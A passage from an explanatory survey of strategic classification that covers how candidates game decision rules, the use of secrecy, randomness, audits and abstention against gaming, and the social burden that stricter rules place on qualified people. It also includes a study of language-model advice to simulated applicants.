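If both features are equally easy to fake, candidates who know the true weights raise the decision by 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, for each unit of gaming ability. Mistaken candidates raise it by 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.50, so the bias makes decisions more accurate. If the second feature is ten times as easy to fake, the figures become 1.04 and 1.40, and the bias makes decisions less accurate. The second case may well be common, because an assessor that anticipates gaming has a reason to give easily faked features a low weight. Candidates who overestimate that weight would undo some of the benefit of lowering it.

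### Why exact best response is a fragile assumption

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, criticise the assumption of exact best response more generally. They argue that it produces brittle predictions and rules that are stricter than necessary. The running example, in which acceptance is worth raising the shown score by up to 0.25, illustrates both problems.

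If candidates best respond exactly to a published cutoff of 0.5, one at 0.26 makes a large change and one at 0.24 makes none. Real populations often respond more smoothly.

The models' predictions can also change when a few people don't respond as assumed. If everyone best responds, cutoffs of 0.625 and 0.75 are both performatively stable. But if one candidate in ten never games, an assessor using a cutoff of 0.75 sees some candidates with scores between 0.5 and 0.75, all of them honest and qualified. Retraining on these data lowers the cutoff to 0.5, where gaming resumes.

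Retraining from 0.5 first raises the cutoff step by step, as before, but each step also rejects more of the honest, qualified candidates. At about 0.62, returning to 0.5 would cause fewer errors on the latest data, so the cutoff drops back and the cycle starts again. No cutoff is stable, however small the share of candidates who never game. The assessor's best choice is still to commit to 0.75, but this wrongly rejects qualified candidates who would have got in by gaming, and they make up 2.5% of all candidates.

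Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative called noisy response, which adds a random error to the score or other target that each candidate aims for. A small change in the rule then causes only a small change in the population's overall behaviour. They show that the best cutoff is less strict under noisy response than under exact best response, if candidates are willing to spend the same amount in both cases. In their simulations, the best cutoff falls as the noise grows and approaches the one for exact best response as the noise disappears.

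In a simple version of this idea, candidates in the running example aim above the cutoff to be safe, and their margins vary randomly between 0 and 0.1. A candidate who aims 0.05 too high can get in only if their true score is no more than 0.2 below the cutoff, because the margin uses up 0.05 of the 0.25 that acceptance is worth. Half of the candidates have a margin above 0.05 and half have one below it, so the best cutoff is 0.70, which misclassifies 2.5% of candidates. A cutoff of 0.75, designed for candidates who aim exactly at the cutoff, would misclassify 5%, all of them qualified candidates it rejects.

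The assessor has to estimate the size of the noise as well as the cost function, and Jagadeesan and colleagues show that it can do so by gathering information about individuals. The Kenyan results support their general concern, since a model of exact responses greatly overestimated the damage to standard rules. But the results do not directly test noisy response, because payments in Kenya mostly rose gradually with the predicted value, so there was no cutoff to aim for. The researchers also modelled variation in people's ability to game, rather than in how accurately they aimed.

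### Candidates who ask a language model

Candidates who can't work out a good response may ask a chatbot for one. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested the advice of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Each model advised 1,000 simulated candidates in each of five settings (hiring, personal income, law school, loans and public assistance), with profiles taken from public data. The researchers assumed that every candidate would follow the advice exactly, so the study provides no evidence about what people would do with it.

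The language models received a candidate's profile and a description of the task, but not the decision rule. They had to weigh costs against rewards and state how much effort to put into each feature. The researchers compared these answers with those of a theoretical candidate who knows how the score rises with each feature and whose cost is half the squared effort. Because the rules were linear before being converted to a score between 0 and 1, the recommended effort in theory is the same for every candidate in a setting. The language models' advice varied with the profile.

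The table shows how much the average score rose.

| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The gains were fairly close to the theoretical gains in law school and public assistance, and GPT-5 exceeded them in hiring. A larger gain doesn't always mean better advice, because the theoretical candidate stops when more effort is no longer worth its cost. In public assistance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised scores by about 2% more than the theoretical candidate did, but their average recommendations imply a cost at least a third higher. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes recommended effort that cost more than it gained.

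Similar gains could come from different advice. In hiring, the theory puts nearly all the effort into computer skills (0.99) and about zero into education. GPT-5 put 0.68 into computer skills and 0.38 into education, and GPT-4o divided most of the effort almost equally between the two. The models usually spread effort more evenly than the theory, but for law school both GPT-4o and GPT-5 spread it less evenly. GPT-5 recommended putting almost everything into the admission test and hardly anything into grades, while the theory gave grades about half as much effort as the test.

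GPT-5's average advice was the closest of the three to the theory in hiring, personal income and public assistance, and the furthest from it in the other two settings. The largest mismatch was in loans, where the rule happened to reward having more real estate loans and slightly penalise a higher monthly income. The theoretical candidate therefore put most of its effort into taking out real estate loans. All three models instead recommended cutting debt and earning more, which is sensible advice for applying to most lenders. Their advice achieved about a tenth of the possible gain at best, because they couldn't infer this rule's quirks from general knowledge about lending.

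## Do secrecy, randomness or audits work better than a stricter rule?

Raising the cutoff to 0.75 classifies every candidate correctly in the running example, but some qualified candidates then have to spend resources to raise their scores. A stricter rule also fails if the maximum possible score is too low. An assessor could instead hide the rule, make some decisions at random, or check whether candidates' claims are true.

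### Hiding the rule

Candidates can't aim for a cutoff they don't know. In the Kenyan experiment, a standard rule hidden from participants had a smaller typical error than an adjusted rule they could see. But each offer lasted only a week, while a lender's rule may have to stay secret for years. Hardt and colleagues warned in their original paper that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. In Germany, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the country's secret credit-scoring formula.

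Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study candidates who see some past cases with the assessor's decisions and estimate the rule from them. The assessor has chosen a rule f that would work well if everyone knew it, and keeps it secret as an extra precaution. Candidates best respond to their estimate, f̂. Write err(f, f̂) for the assessor's error in that case and err(f, f) for its error if it publishes the rule. The price of opacity is

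err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

Hiding the rule can cause many more errors even when people's estimate of it is only slightly off. Suppose the assessor in the running example hides its cutoff of 0.75 and everyone believes it is 0.74. Candidates with true scores from 0.49 to 0.74 raise their scores to 0.74, and the assessor rejects them all. Those between 0.74 and 0.75 think they already pass, so they do nothing and are rejected too. The assessor rejects every qualified candidate below 0.75, a quarter of the population, although the estimated and actual rules differ on only 1% of true scores.

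| Actual cutoff | Candidates' estimate | True scores that get in | Wrong decisions if hidden | Wrong decisions if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 and above | 25% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.51 and above | 1% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 and above | 0% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.26 and above | 24% | 25% |

Secrecy helps in the last two rows because the cutoff of 0.5 is too lenient once people game it. Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a rule can turn acceptances into rejections, but never the reverse. People who know the rule will get in whenever doing so is worth the effort, so a wrong guess about the rule can only keep people out. Hiding a rule therefore has the same effect as making it stricter, but the assessor doesn't control how much stricter it becomes.

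This also leads to their condition for a positive price. Let E be the share of candidates who would be accepted under the published rule but not under the hidden one. Rejecting them corrects a mistake only if they are unqualified, and the published rule wrongly accepts at most err(f, f) of all candidates. The other rejections, at least E − err(f, f), are new mistakes, so the price of opacity is at least E − 2·err(f, f). The price is certain to be positive if E is more than twice the published rule's error, so when that rule is more accurate, a smaller E is enough to guarantee that secrecy does harm.

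In a simulation with normally distributed scores, keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when candidates saw only a few past cases. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once they saw around 100 cases, even though their estimates of the rule were almost exact by then. The best cutoff requires about 48% of candidates, all of them qualified, to raise their scores, and if they underestimate the cutoff even slightly, all of them are rejected.

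The researchers also used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, to predict the site's risk rating from six features, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. When simulated applicants knew the rule, the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues was roughly 84% accurate, about the same as a standard classifier without gaming. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few cases, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. With 1,024 cases, most applicants changed their features in the right direction, but many stopped just short of the boundary.

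These applicants took their estimates at face value. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) calls such candidates naive and contrasts them with Bayesian ones, who combine what they observe with their prior beliefs. In the running example, a candidate who suspects that 0.74 may be slightly too low can aim for 0.76 and get in. If everyone did that, the error would fall from 25% to 1%. A near miss also matters less when the reward rises gradually with the score, as payments did in Kenya. That may be one reason secrecy worked well there. Secrecy is therefore likely to add the most error when the cutoff is strict and candidates know it almost exactly and aim for it without a margin.

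An assessor can also release true but incomplete information about its rule, instead of keeping the rule secret or disclosing it fully. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that this can sometimes raise the assessor's accuracy. The information has to be enough for qualified candidates to pass, but not for unqualified ones.

### Withholding advice

A lender with a secret rule can still offer recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant what to change, such as which debts to pay off. In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) explain why a lender may prefer not to. An applicant who follows the advice becomes more creditworthy, which benefits the lender. But if the applicant shares the advice on an online forum, others can imitate the recommended profile without becoming more creditworthy. The advice is especially useful to them because it describes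 a profile close to the approval boundary, which is easier to imitate than that of a typical successful applicant.

Suppose a bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default. It can give advice to one applicant, and if it does, she will pay off her debts, get a loan and repay it. But there is a 70% chance that she will then post her new profile online, where two unqualified applicants would copy it, get loans and default. The expected value of giving the advice is 1 − 0.7 × 2, or −0.4, so the bank doesn't give it. If only one applicant would copy her, the advice would be worth 0.3 and the bank would give it.

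Chen and colleagues simulated this with datasets on law students, personal income and German borrowers, also with a 70% chance of sharing. As the assessor advised more of the rejected candidates, the share who improved generally fell and the share who faked their features rose. Subsidizing improvement had the opposite effect, and when improvement was free almost everyone chose it. The costs of improving and faking were random in each run, so the results show the problem can arise but not how often real lenders face it.

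### Making some decisions at random

A stricter rule is impossible if unqualified candidates can reach the maximum score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with only two possible scores, 1 and 2. Half of the candidates are qualified and have a true score of 2. The unqualified half have a true score of 1. Acceptance is worth 1 to a candidate, and turning a 1 into a 2 costs 0.5.

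If the assessor accepts only candidates who show a 2, everyone shows a 2 and half of the decisions are wrong. Accepting everybody or nobody is no better, and the assessor can't demand a higher score because 2 is the maximum. A random rule does better if it accepts every candidate who shows a 2 and gives each candidate who shows a 1 a 50% chance. Faking a 2 then raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, a gain worth 0.5. This equals the cost of faking, so nobody has a reason to fake. Raising the 50% chance slightly would make faking a clear loss. The assessor accepts all the qualified candidates and half of the unqualified ones, so 75% of its decisions are correct.

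Randomness can also reduce spending when a stricter cutoff is available. In the running example, the assessor could reject everyone scoring up to 0.375, accept everyone scoring 0.625 or more, and raise the chance of acceptance steadily in between. Each extra 0.01 of score adds 4 percentage points to the chance of acceptance and costs 0.04, so gaming brings no net gain.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average spending by qualified candidates, per member of the population | Accuracy minus spending |
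|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.75 | 100% | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Gradual rise from 0.375 to 0.625 | 93.75% | 0 | 0.9375 |

Braverman and Garg call the last column efficiency. They prove that, for a broad class of costs on a single feature, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to manipulate. The proof requires spending to count at least as much as accuracy. In this example, the cutoff of 0.75 would beat the gradual rule if spending counted less than half as much as accuracy. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider only accuracy and prove that the best random rule is at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, and sometimes more accurate.

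The drawback is that candidates with the same score can get different results. Under the gradual rule, a qualified candidate with a score of 0.55 has a 30% chance of rejection. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with identical features, and that college admissions in some places must not depend on chance.

The assessor also has an incentive to abandon the gradual rule, as it would a promise to underuse its data. Once nobody games the rule, the assessor sees true scores and could make every decision correctly by switching to a cutoff of 0.5. Braverman and Garg prove that this incentive exists for any random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. Competition among assessors also weakens the effect of randomness. An applicant with an independent 50% chance at each of five colleges has a 97% chance of at least one offer, so the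 colleges would have to coordinate their probabilities to keep the intended effect.

Adding noise to the measurement can solve the commitment problem. In the test with two scores, suppose that candidates with a true score of 1 show a 2 half the time by luck. The assessor sees only the shown score and accepts every 2. As before, faking raises the chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points for a cost of 0.5, and accuracy is 75%. But two-thirds of the candidates who show a 2 are now qualified, and none of those who show a 1 are. Accepting every 2 and rejecting every 1 is therefore still the best decision once the scores are in, so the assessor has no reason to break its promise. Braverman and Garg suggest creating this kind of noise by limiting the information that assessors receive.

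Random noise helps with a cutoff because it spreads out the sudden jump from rejection to acceptance. Ball found that noise doesn't improve a linear score. In a linear rule, each extra point raises the decision by the same amount with or without noise, so the incentive to game stays the same.

### Auditing claims

Tax authorities can't stop people from writing a false number on a form, but they can check some of the forms and fine those who lied. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, apply this to social services. An agency might decide who gets housing partly from government records and partly from what applicants report about themselves, such as past drug use. Lying costs nothing in this model unless an audit reveals it. A liar then loses the benefit, worth 1, and pays a fine c. If the chance of an audit is a,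 an unqualified applicant who lies can expect

(1 − a) − a·c.

An ineligible claimant who reports honestly gets nothing, so they expect no gain from lying when the agency audits a share a of claims that is at least 1/(1 + c), where c is the fine. With a fine of 1, the agency has to check half of the claims, and with a fine of 4, a fifth. Without audits, it can make everyone report truthfully only by ignoring self-reports.

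When everyone above a threshold gets the benefit, the agency's best policy is to audit all suspicious claims with equal probability. A claim is suspicious if someone with the same government records could gain by making it falsely. If the agency checked some suspicious claims less often, liars would choose those. Estornell and colleagues show that working out which claims are suspicious can be NP-hard. If only a fixed number of applicants can receive the benefit, equal auditing is not always optimal, but it comes close.

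Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (September 2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add manipulation costs and honest improvement, and let the assessor choose the classifier and the audits together. Let p be the chance that an audit detects a fake, and Δ the difference for the candidate between being accepted and being caught. Faking then costs an extra p·Δ on average. The candidate stops faking when

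p·Δ ≥ D,

where D is what faking saves compared with the best honest alternative.

In one example, a loan applicant's payoff falls by 0.3 for overstating income, 0.2 for overstating assets, or 0.6 for earning a credential. Acceptance adds 1 and getting caught subtracts 1, so the difference between them, Δ, is 2. If audits detect 5% of fakes, the expected losses from the two lies, including the risk of getting caught, are 0.4 and 0.3, and the applicant overstates assets. At 40%, the losses are 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. Rates of 20% for assets and 15% for income would have been enough. Auditing only assets would not work, because the applicant would overstate income. An applicant with no honest route worth taking would give up once faking stopped being worthwhile.

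In the running example, suppose the scores candidates show are claims the assessor can check, and Δ is again 2. Audits then let the assessor keep the cutoff at 0.5, where qualified candidates can pass without inflating their scores.

| Chance of detecting a fake | True scores that still fake | Candidates wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 to 0.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.30 to 0.5 | 18% |
| 25% | 0.375 to 0.5 | 9.4% |
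| 50% | None | 0% |

Audits can be even more useful when the cutoff can't be raised. In the test with two scores, faking a 2 brings a net gain of 0.5, so a detection rate of 25% deters everyone and makes every decision correct. The best random rule gets only 75% of them right. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the benefit of audits can be very large when a feature is informative, easy to fake and limited in range. If the range is unlimited, a high enough cutoff can often separate candidates without audits.

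The calculations so far assume that audits never accuse an honest person. Suppose instead that they wrongly flag honest candidates at a tenth of the rate at which they catch fakes. At a detection rate of 50%, 5% of qualified candidates in the running example would lose their place and incur the penalty. Raising the detection rate further would only do harm, because at 50% nobody is faking any more. Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies for improvement partly because a subsidy can't punish an innocent person and doesn't require the assessor to verify anything.

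The assessor can also get the same deterrence from fewer audits and harsher penalties. If the penalty Δ rises from 2 to 10, a detection rate of 10% is enough, and the share of honest candidates wrongly flagged falls from 5% to 1%. Honest candidates still lose 0.1 on average, but a fifth as many are penalized, and each of them loses five times as much. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm of a false accusation rises faster than the penalty. Under that assumption, a planner who counts this harm chooses more audits and milder penalties than a firm that doesn't.

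An audit works only if there is a fact to check. A lender can compare a claimed income with tax records, and an exam board can watch for cheating. But if an inspector visited the parents who bought books to impress a school, he would find nothing wrong. Audits don't help against this kind of gaming, which involves no false claim, because they can't show that a true feature no longer indicates what it used to. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also note that concealed audits deter less if candidates underestimate how likely they are. Their results come from theory and simulations, so they don't show how strongly real applicants would respond.

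### Declining to decide

An assessor that can't check every claim might send only doubtful cases to a human reviewer. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) model this with a classifier that can abstain at a fixed penalty per case, and a candidate who gains nothing from an abstention. They prove that the option, used optimally, never raises the assessor's loss, which is true almost by definition because the assessor could choose never to abstain.

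In the one-dimensional case, the classifier's cutoff is fixed and the assessor abstains on all scores within a certain distance of it. Candidates have to get past this band to be accepted, which makes faking harder.

In the running example, an abstention band from 0.25 to 0.75 around the fixed cutoff of 0.5 keeps out every unqualified candidate. Qualified candidates below 0.75 raise their scores to 0.75, as they would under a cutoff of 0.75. The unqualified quarter between 0.25 and 0.5 stay in the band, and the assessor must spend resources reviewing them. If the assessor abstained only from 0.5 to just under 0.75, nobody would show a score in the band, so there would be nothing to review. The result would be identical to a cutoff of 0.75, including what qualified candidates spend to raise their scores. In this example, abstention therefore lets an assessor that can't change its classifier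 raise the effective cutoff, but it has no advantage for one that can.

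## What does a gaming-resistant rule cost the people who qualify?

Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 removes every error from the running example, but candidates spend just as much on gaming. At 0.5, all of the spending comes from unqualified candidates between 0.25 and 0.5. They make up a quarter of the population and spend an average of 0.5 each, or 0.125 averaged over all candidates. At 0.75, the same amount comes from the quarter between 0.5 and 0.75, who were already qualified.

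*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the social burden as the lowest cost at which a qualified candidate could get accepted, averaged over all qualified candidates. This cost is zero for anyone whose true features already pass. In the running example, the social burden is zero at a cutoff of 0.5. At 0.75, half of the qualified candidates have no cost and the other half have an average cost of 0.5, so the burden is 0.25, a quarter of what acceptance is worth. For a cutoff t between 0.5 and 0.75, the burden is 4(t − 0.5)².

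| Cutoff | Wrong decisions | Spending by the unqualified, per member of the population | Spending by the qualified, per member of the population | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 12.5% | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Each further gain in accuracy adds more social burden than the last. Moving the cutoff halfway, to 0.625, removes half of the errors and imposes a quarter of the full burden. An assessor that wanted the lowest sum of error rate and social burden would stop there, with a total of 0.1875 compared with 0.25 at either end.

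Among qualified candidates, those who only just qualify have to spend the most. At a cutoff of 0.75, a candidate with a true score of 0.51 has to spend 0.96 to gain something worth 1. A strict cutoff can hardly avoid this, because it keeps out the candidate at 0.49 only if reaching it takes slightly more than acceptance is worth, and the candidate at 0.51 has to spend almost as much. Levanon and Rosenfeld give an example in which all the qualified candidates are this close to the line, so the most accurate rule leaves them with almost no benefit from acceptance.

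### The candidate who refuses to game

Some qualified candidates won't inflate their scores, out of principle or because they don't know that others do. One with a true score of 0.6 would pass a cutoff of 0.5 but is rejected when the cutoff is raised to 0.75. If everyone else best responds, only honest, qualified candidates still show a 0.6, so the assessor can tell that the rejection is a mistake. But if the assessor accepted that score, unqualified candidates would again inflate theirs to reach it.

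If every qualified candidate below 0.75 refused to game, the strict cutoff would be only 75% accurate, no better than the naive one, and all its errors would be rejections of qualified people. Geary and colleagues acknowledge that their own gaming-resistant networks have this problem. People who don't want to game must either do so or risk being wrongly rejected, and the researchers know of no adequate solution.

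The most accurate test may require good candidates to cheat. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) use the example of a regulator that tests cars for emissions and a manufacturer that can make a car look cleaner during the test. If cheating is expensive enough, the best test sets a standard stricter than the legal one, just high enough that the manufacturer gains nothing by cheating to get an illegal car past it. The manufacturer then has to cheat to get legal cars that miss the stricter standard through the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that an optimal test needs it. If every legal car could pass without cheating, the manufacturer would make some illegal cars look legal.

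The test is "optimal" only in terms of the regulator's decisions, because its designer gives no weight to what manufacturers spend. In the running example, the gradual random rule from the previous section avoided this spending, but its accuracy was 93.75% instead of 100%.

### Why accuracy raises the burden

Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. Let ℓ(x) be the probability that a candidate with true features x is qualified. They call a cost outcome monotonic if it meets three conditions:

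- Changing to features with the same or a lower ℓ is free, and changing to features with a higher ℓ is not.
- Reaching a given higher ℓ costs more for a candidate who starts lower.
- From a given start, a higher ℓ costs more to reach than a lower one.

Together, these conditions mean that the cost depends only on the probabilities before and after the change. Two sets of features with the same ℓ cost the same to reach, even if one involves buying books and the other hiring a tutor.

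Any rule therefore works like a cutoff on ℓ, for the same reason as with separable costs. The cutoff, τ, is the lowest ℓ among the features the rule accepts, because candidates have no reason to aim higher. Replacing the rule with this cutoff leaves accuracy and social burden unchanged.

The naive assessor, which ignores gaming, accepts candidates who are more likely than not to be qualified, so it sets τ at 0.5. The rest of the proof compares this with other cutoffs:

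1. Lowering τ below 0.5 can't improve accuracy. It admits only more candidates who are probably unqualified, so any rule more accurate than the naive one must have a higher cutoff.
2. A higher cutoff never makes acceptance cheaper for anyone.
3. If accuracy has changed, the higher cutoff must exclude some candidates who used to get in, and acceptance has become more expensive for them. Since every candidate has some chance of being qualified, these higher costs count towards the social burden, which must rise.

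The running example fits these conditions exactly if the true score is the probability of being qualified, so that 60% of candidates at 0.6 are qualified. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 then raises accuracy from 69% to 75%, the most that any rule could achieve even without gaming, but it also raises the social burden from 0.17 to 0.56. The burden is larger than in the original example because some qualified candidates now have low scores. A qualified candidate at 0.3 would have to spend 1.8 to reach 0.75. Acceptance is worth only 1, so this candidate doesn't try, but the 1.8 still counts toward the burden.

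Raising the cutoff above its most accurate value reduces accuracy and increases the burden, so the theorem doesn't imply that every strict rule is a reasonable compromise. In the original version of the running example, an assessor that lowers its cutoff from 0.8 to 0.75 eliminates its 5% error rate and reduces the burden from 0.36 to 0.25. The choice is therefore between the naive cutoff and the Stackelberg one.

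Milli and colleagues argue that many assessors should choose a cutoff between the naive one and the fully gaming-resistant one. An aid organisation that uses a classifier after a natural disaster must avoid wasting supplies on people who game it, but those who need help may find it very hard to change their features to meet a higher cutoff. An assessor might also start with the naive cutoff and raise it gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a new rule.

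### Gentler equilibria

An assessor may also have a strategic reason to choose a lower cutoff. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice, so the assessor's cutoff must be performatively stable. Milli and colleagues prove that the Nash cutoffs form a range if costs change smoothly and every probability from 0 to 1 occurs in the population. The Stackelberg cutoff is the strictest in that range, so all the others impose a lower social burden.

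In the running example, the range is from 0.625, where retraining from 0.5 stopped, to 0.75. At the lower end, the burden is 0.0625 instead of 0.25.

Lowering the burden also lowers accuracy, so an assessor that can commit to a rule and cares only about its own errors will still choose 0.75. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer argued in 2012 that the Stackelberg rule is too cautious even for the assessor, because real people don't respond optimally. Zrnic and colleagues mention the rule's social burden as a reason to consider games in which the candidates move first.

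### When the trade-off can be avoided

Under outcome-monotonic costs, the assessor can resist gaming only by raising the cutoff. With several features, it may instead be able to rely on those that are harder to fake. Suppose a second test in the running example measures the same true score but costs 40 per unit to inflate instead of 4. If the assessor uses this test and keeps the cutoff at 0.5, only candidates within 0.025 of the cutoff will game it. Errors fall from 25% to 2.5%, and the social burden stays at zero.

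In practice, features can differ this much in how hard they are to fake, as texts and calls did in the Kenyan experiment. The theorem therefore describes the choice left after an assessor has made the best use of features that are hard to fake.

Rules with similar accuracy can differ in how much they burden the people who qualify. Levanon and Rosenfeld added a penalty for this social burden to their training method and tested it on credit-card default data. A mild penalty reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy.

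In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the assessor publish several possible rules without revealing which one it will use. They assume that candidates change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule on the list. On artificial data with two features, a single published rule reached 88.4% accuracy, and all its errors were rejections of qualified candidates. A list of three rules reached 99.2% with a lower social burden. In another test, longer lists kept raising accuracy, while the burden first fell and then rose moderately. Both papers simulated the candidates' responses, and the 2026 result depends on candidates preparing for every rule.

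### How the burden becomes unequal

Milli and colleagues define the social gap as the social burden on one group minus the burden on another. They identify two ways a stricter cutoff can widen it.

Qualified members of one group may have lower scores than those of another. Suppose the true scores of qualified members are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 in group A, and between 0.5 and 0.9 in group B.

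| Cutoff | Burden on group A | Burden on group B | Social gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The assessor makes no mistakes about either group at 0.75, so a comparison of error rates would not reveal the gap.

Such differences can arise even if both groups have the same share of qualified people. In one of Milli and colleagues' examples, an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications because careless applicants make more of them. Non-native speakers also make such errors for reasons unrelated to care, so they look less promising than equally qualified native speakers.

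Their theorem requires that, for every value of ℓ below 1, a larger share of qualified members fall below that value in group B than in group A. It also requires that starting at a higher ℓ reduce a candidate's cost of reaching the cutoff by at least as much when the cutoff is high as when it is low, which is true of linear costs. Under these conditions, the social gap is positive at every cutoff above zero and grows as the cutoff rises.

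The other route is through higher costs. If the groups' qualified members have the same features but every change costs group B κ times as much, the gap is κ − 1 times the burden on group A. With costs of 4 per unit for group A and 6 for group B, κ is 1.5. At a cutoff of 0.75, the burdens are 0.25 and 0.375, and the gap is 0.125. (Some of group B's qualified members would then give up, and the next section covers the errors this causes.)

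Milli and colleagues cite university policies that stop the tenure clock for a year for both mothers and fathers after the birth of a child. These policies widened the gap between men's and women's tenure rates. The suggested reason is that women still did more of the childcare, so men got more research done during the extra year.

### The credit-score study

To see whether real data fit the first route, Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) had prepared the data for a study of fairness, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Milli and colleagues rescaled the scores from their original range of 300 to 850 to a range of 0 to 100. Lenders typically required a 620 for their best interest rates, which became 58 on the new scale. A borrower counted as qualified if they didn't fall at least 90 days behind on any account over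 the next 18 to 24 months.

The data support two of the theorem's premises. First, the chance of repayment rises with the score. Second, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. At each score, the share of repaying borrowers who scored lower was at least as large among Black borrowers as among white borrowers.

Milli and colleagues assumed that each extra point costs a borrower the same amount, α, and calculated the social gap for several values of α. The gap grew with the cutoff every time, but this was almost inevitable under their assumption, because α affects the size of the gap but not its direction. Raising the cutoff by one point adds α to the cost for every qualified borrower still below it. If 40% of one group's qualified borrowers are below the cutoff and 25% of the other's, the gap grows by 0.15α.

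They also calculated the gap assuming higher costs for Black borrowers, and it grew faster. They justify this assumption by noting that paying off debt is easier for people who earn more and that Black workers earn less on average. They did not measure the difference in costs.

Nobody in the data responded to a change in the cutoff, so the study can't show how much borrowers would spend. The scores may also already include some gaming, since Milli and colleagues note that creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to improve their scores. The definition of a qualified borrower is also strict, because it counts a default on any account. At a score of 620, about 18% of borrowers defaulted on at least one account, but the chance of default on any one new loan was only about 2%.

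### Equal acceptance and equal burden

A lower cutoff can help a group whose qualified members have lower scores. Hardt, Price and Srebro calculated that a lender could choose cutoffs that accept the same share of non-defaulters in every group and still earn 92.8% of its maximum profit. They took the scores as given and didn't account for gaming.

Two groups can have the same acceptance rate among their qualified members and still bear different burdens. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) expresses a group's social burden as the share of qualified candidates who fail the rule on their true features, multiplied by the average cost for those candidates to pass. If a tenth of the qualified fail in each group, but passing would cost them 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other, the burdens are 0.02 and 0.08.

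Barrainkua and colleagues' training method gives more weight in each round to the qualified people who would have to change the most. They tested it on a standard income dataset, measuring burden as the distance between a person's features and the recommended ones. In one comparison by race, the burden on the worst-off group fell from 4.56 to 3.01, and accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. The gap between groups widened from 0.03 to 0.85 because the burden on the others fell even more. The researchers consider this better than closing the gap by making the better-off group worse off. Their experiment doesn't include candidates who game the classifier, so it doesn't show whether the burden would stay lower if the classifier also had to defend against gaming.

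### Whose costs should count?

One objection to social burden is that it ignores what unqualified candidates spend. The naive cutoff in the running example has a social burden of zero, even though unqualified candidates spend 0.125 per member of the population on gaming it. Milli and colleagues reply that making acceptance easier for unqualified people may not benefit them, since a borrower who gets a loan and defaults can end up worse off. They add that their results also hold, with a small change to one condition, if the burden is averaged over all candidates.

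That broader average rises from 0.5 to 1.125 in the running example when the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.75. But much of this is money nobody would spend. For example, a candidate with a true score of 0.1 adds 2.6 to the total at the stricter cutoff but in practice does nothing. Counting only the resources candidates actually use, the two cutoffs are equal.

Another measure is candidates' net benefit, the value of acceptance minus what they spend. On average, it falls from 1 to 0.75 for the qualified and from 0.25 to 0 for the unqualified, so both groups lose the same amount. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) reports a measure like this for all users alongside the social burden.

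Milli and colleagues prefer social burden because net benefit depends on what candidates do, and they doubt that people choose exactly the best response. If they measure net benefit instead, greater accuracy still leaves qualified candidates worse off, but a stricter cutoff no longer always widens the gap between groups. Once a disadvantaged group's qualified members have given up trying to meet the cutoff, raising it further doesn't make them any worse off, while the other group continues to lose.

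The reply about harmful loans is also weaker outside lending. An unqualified student who pays for test coaching loses that money whether or not the college admits them, and disaster aid is unlikely to leave a family worse off, even if the family didn't strictly need it.

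## What happens when some groups can manipulate more cheaply than others?

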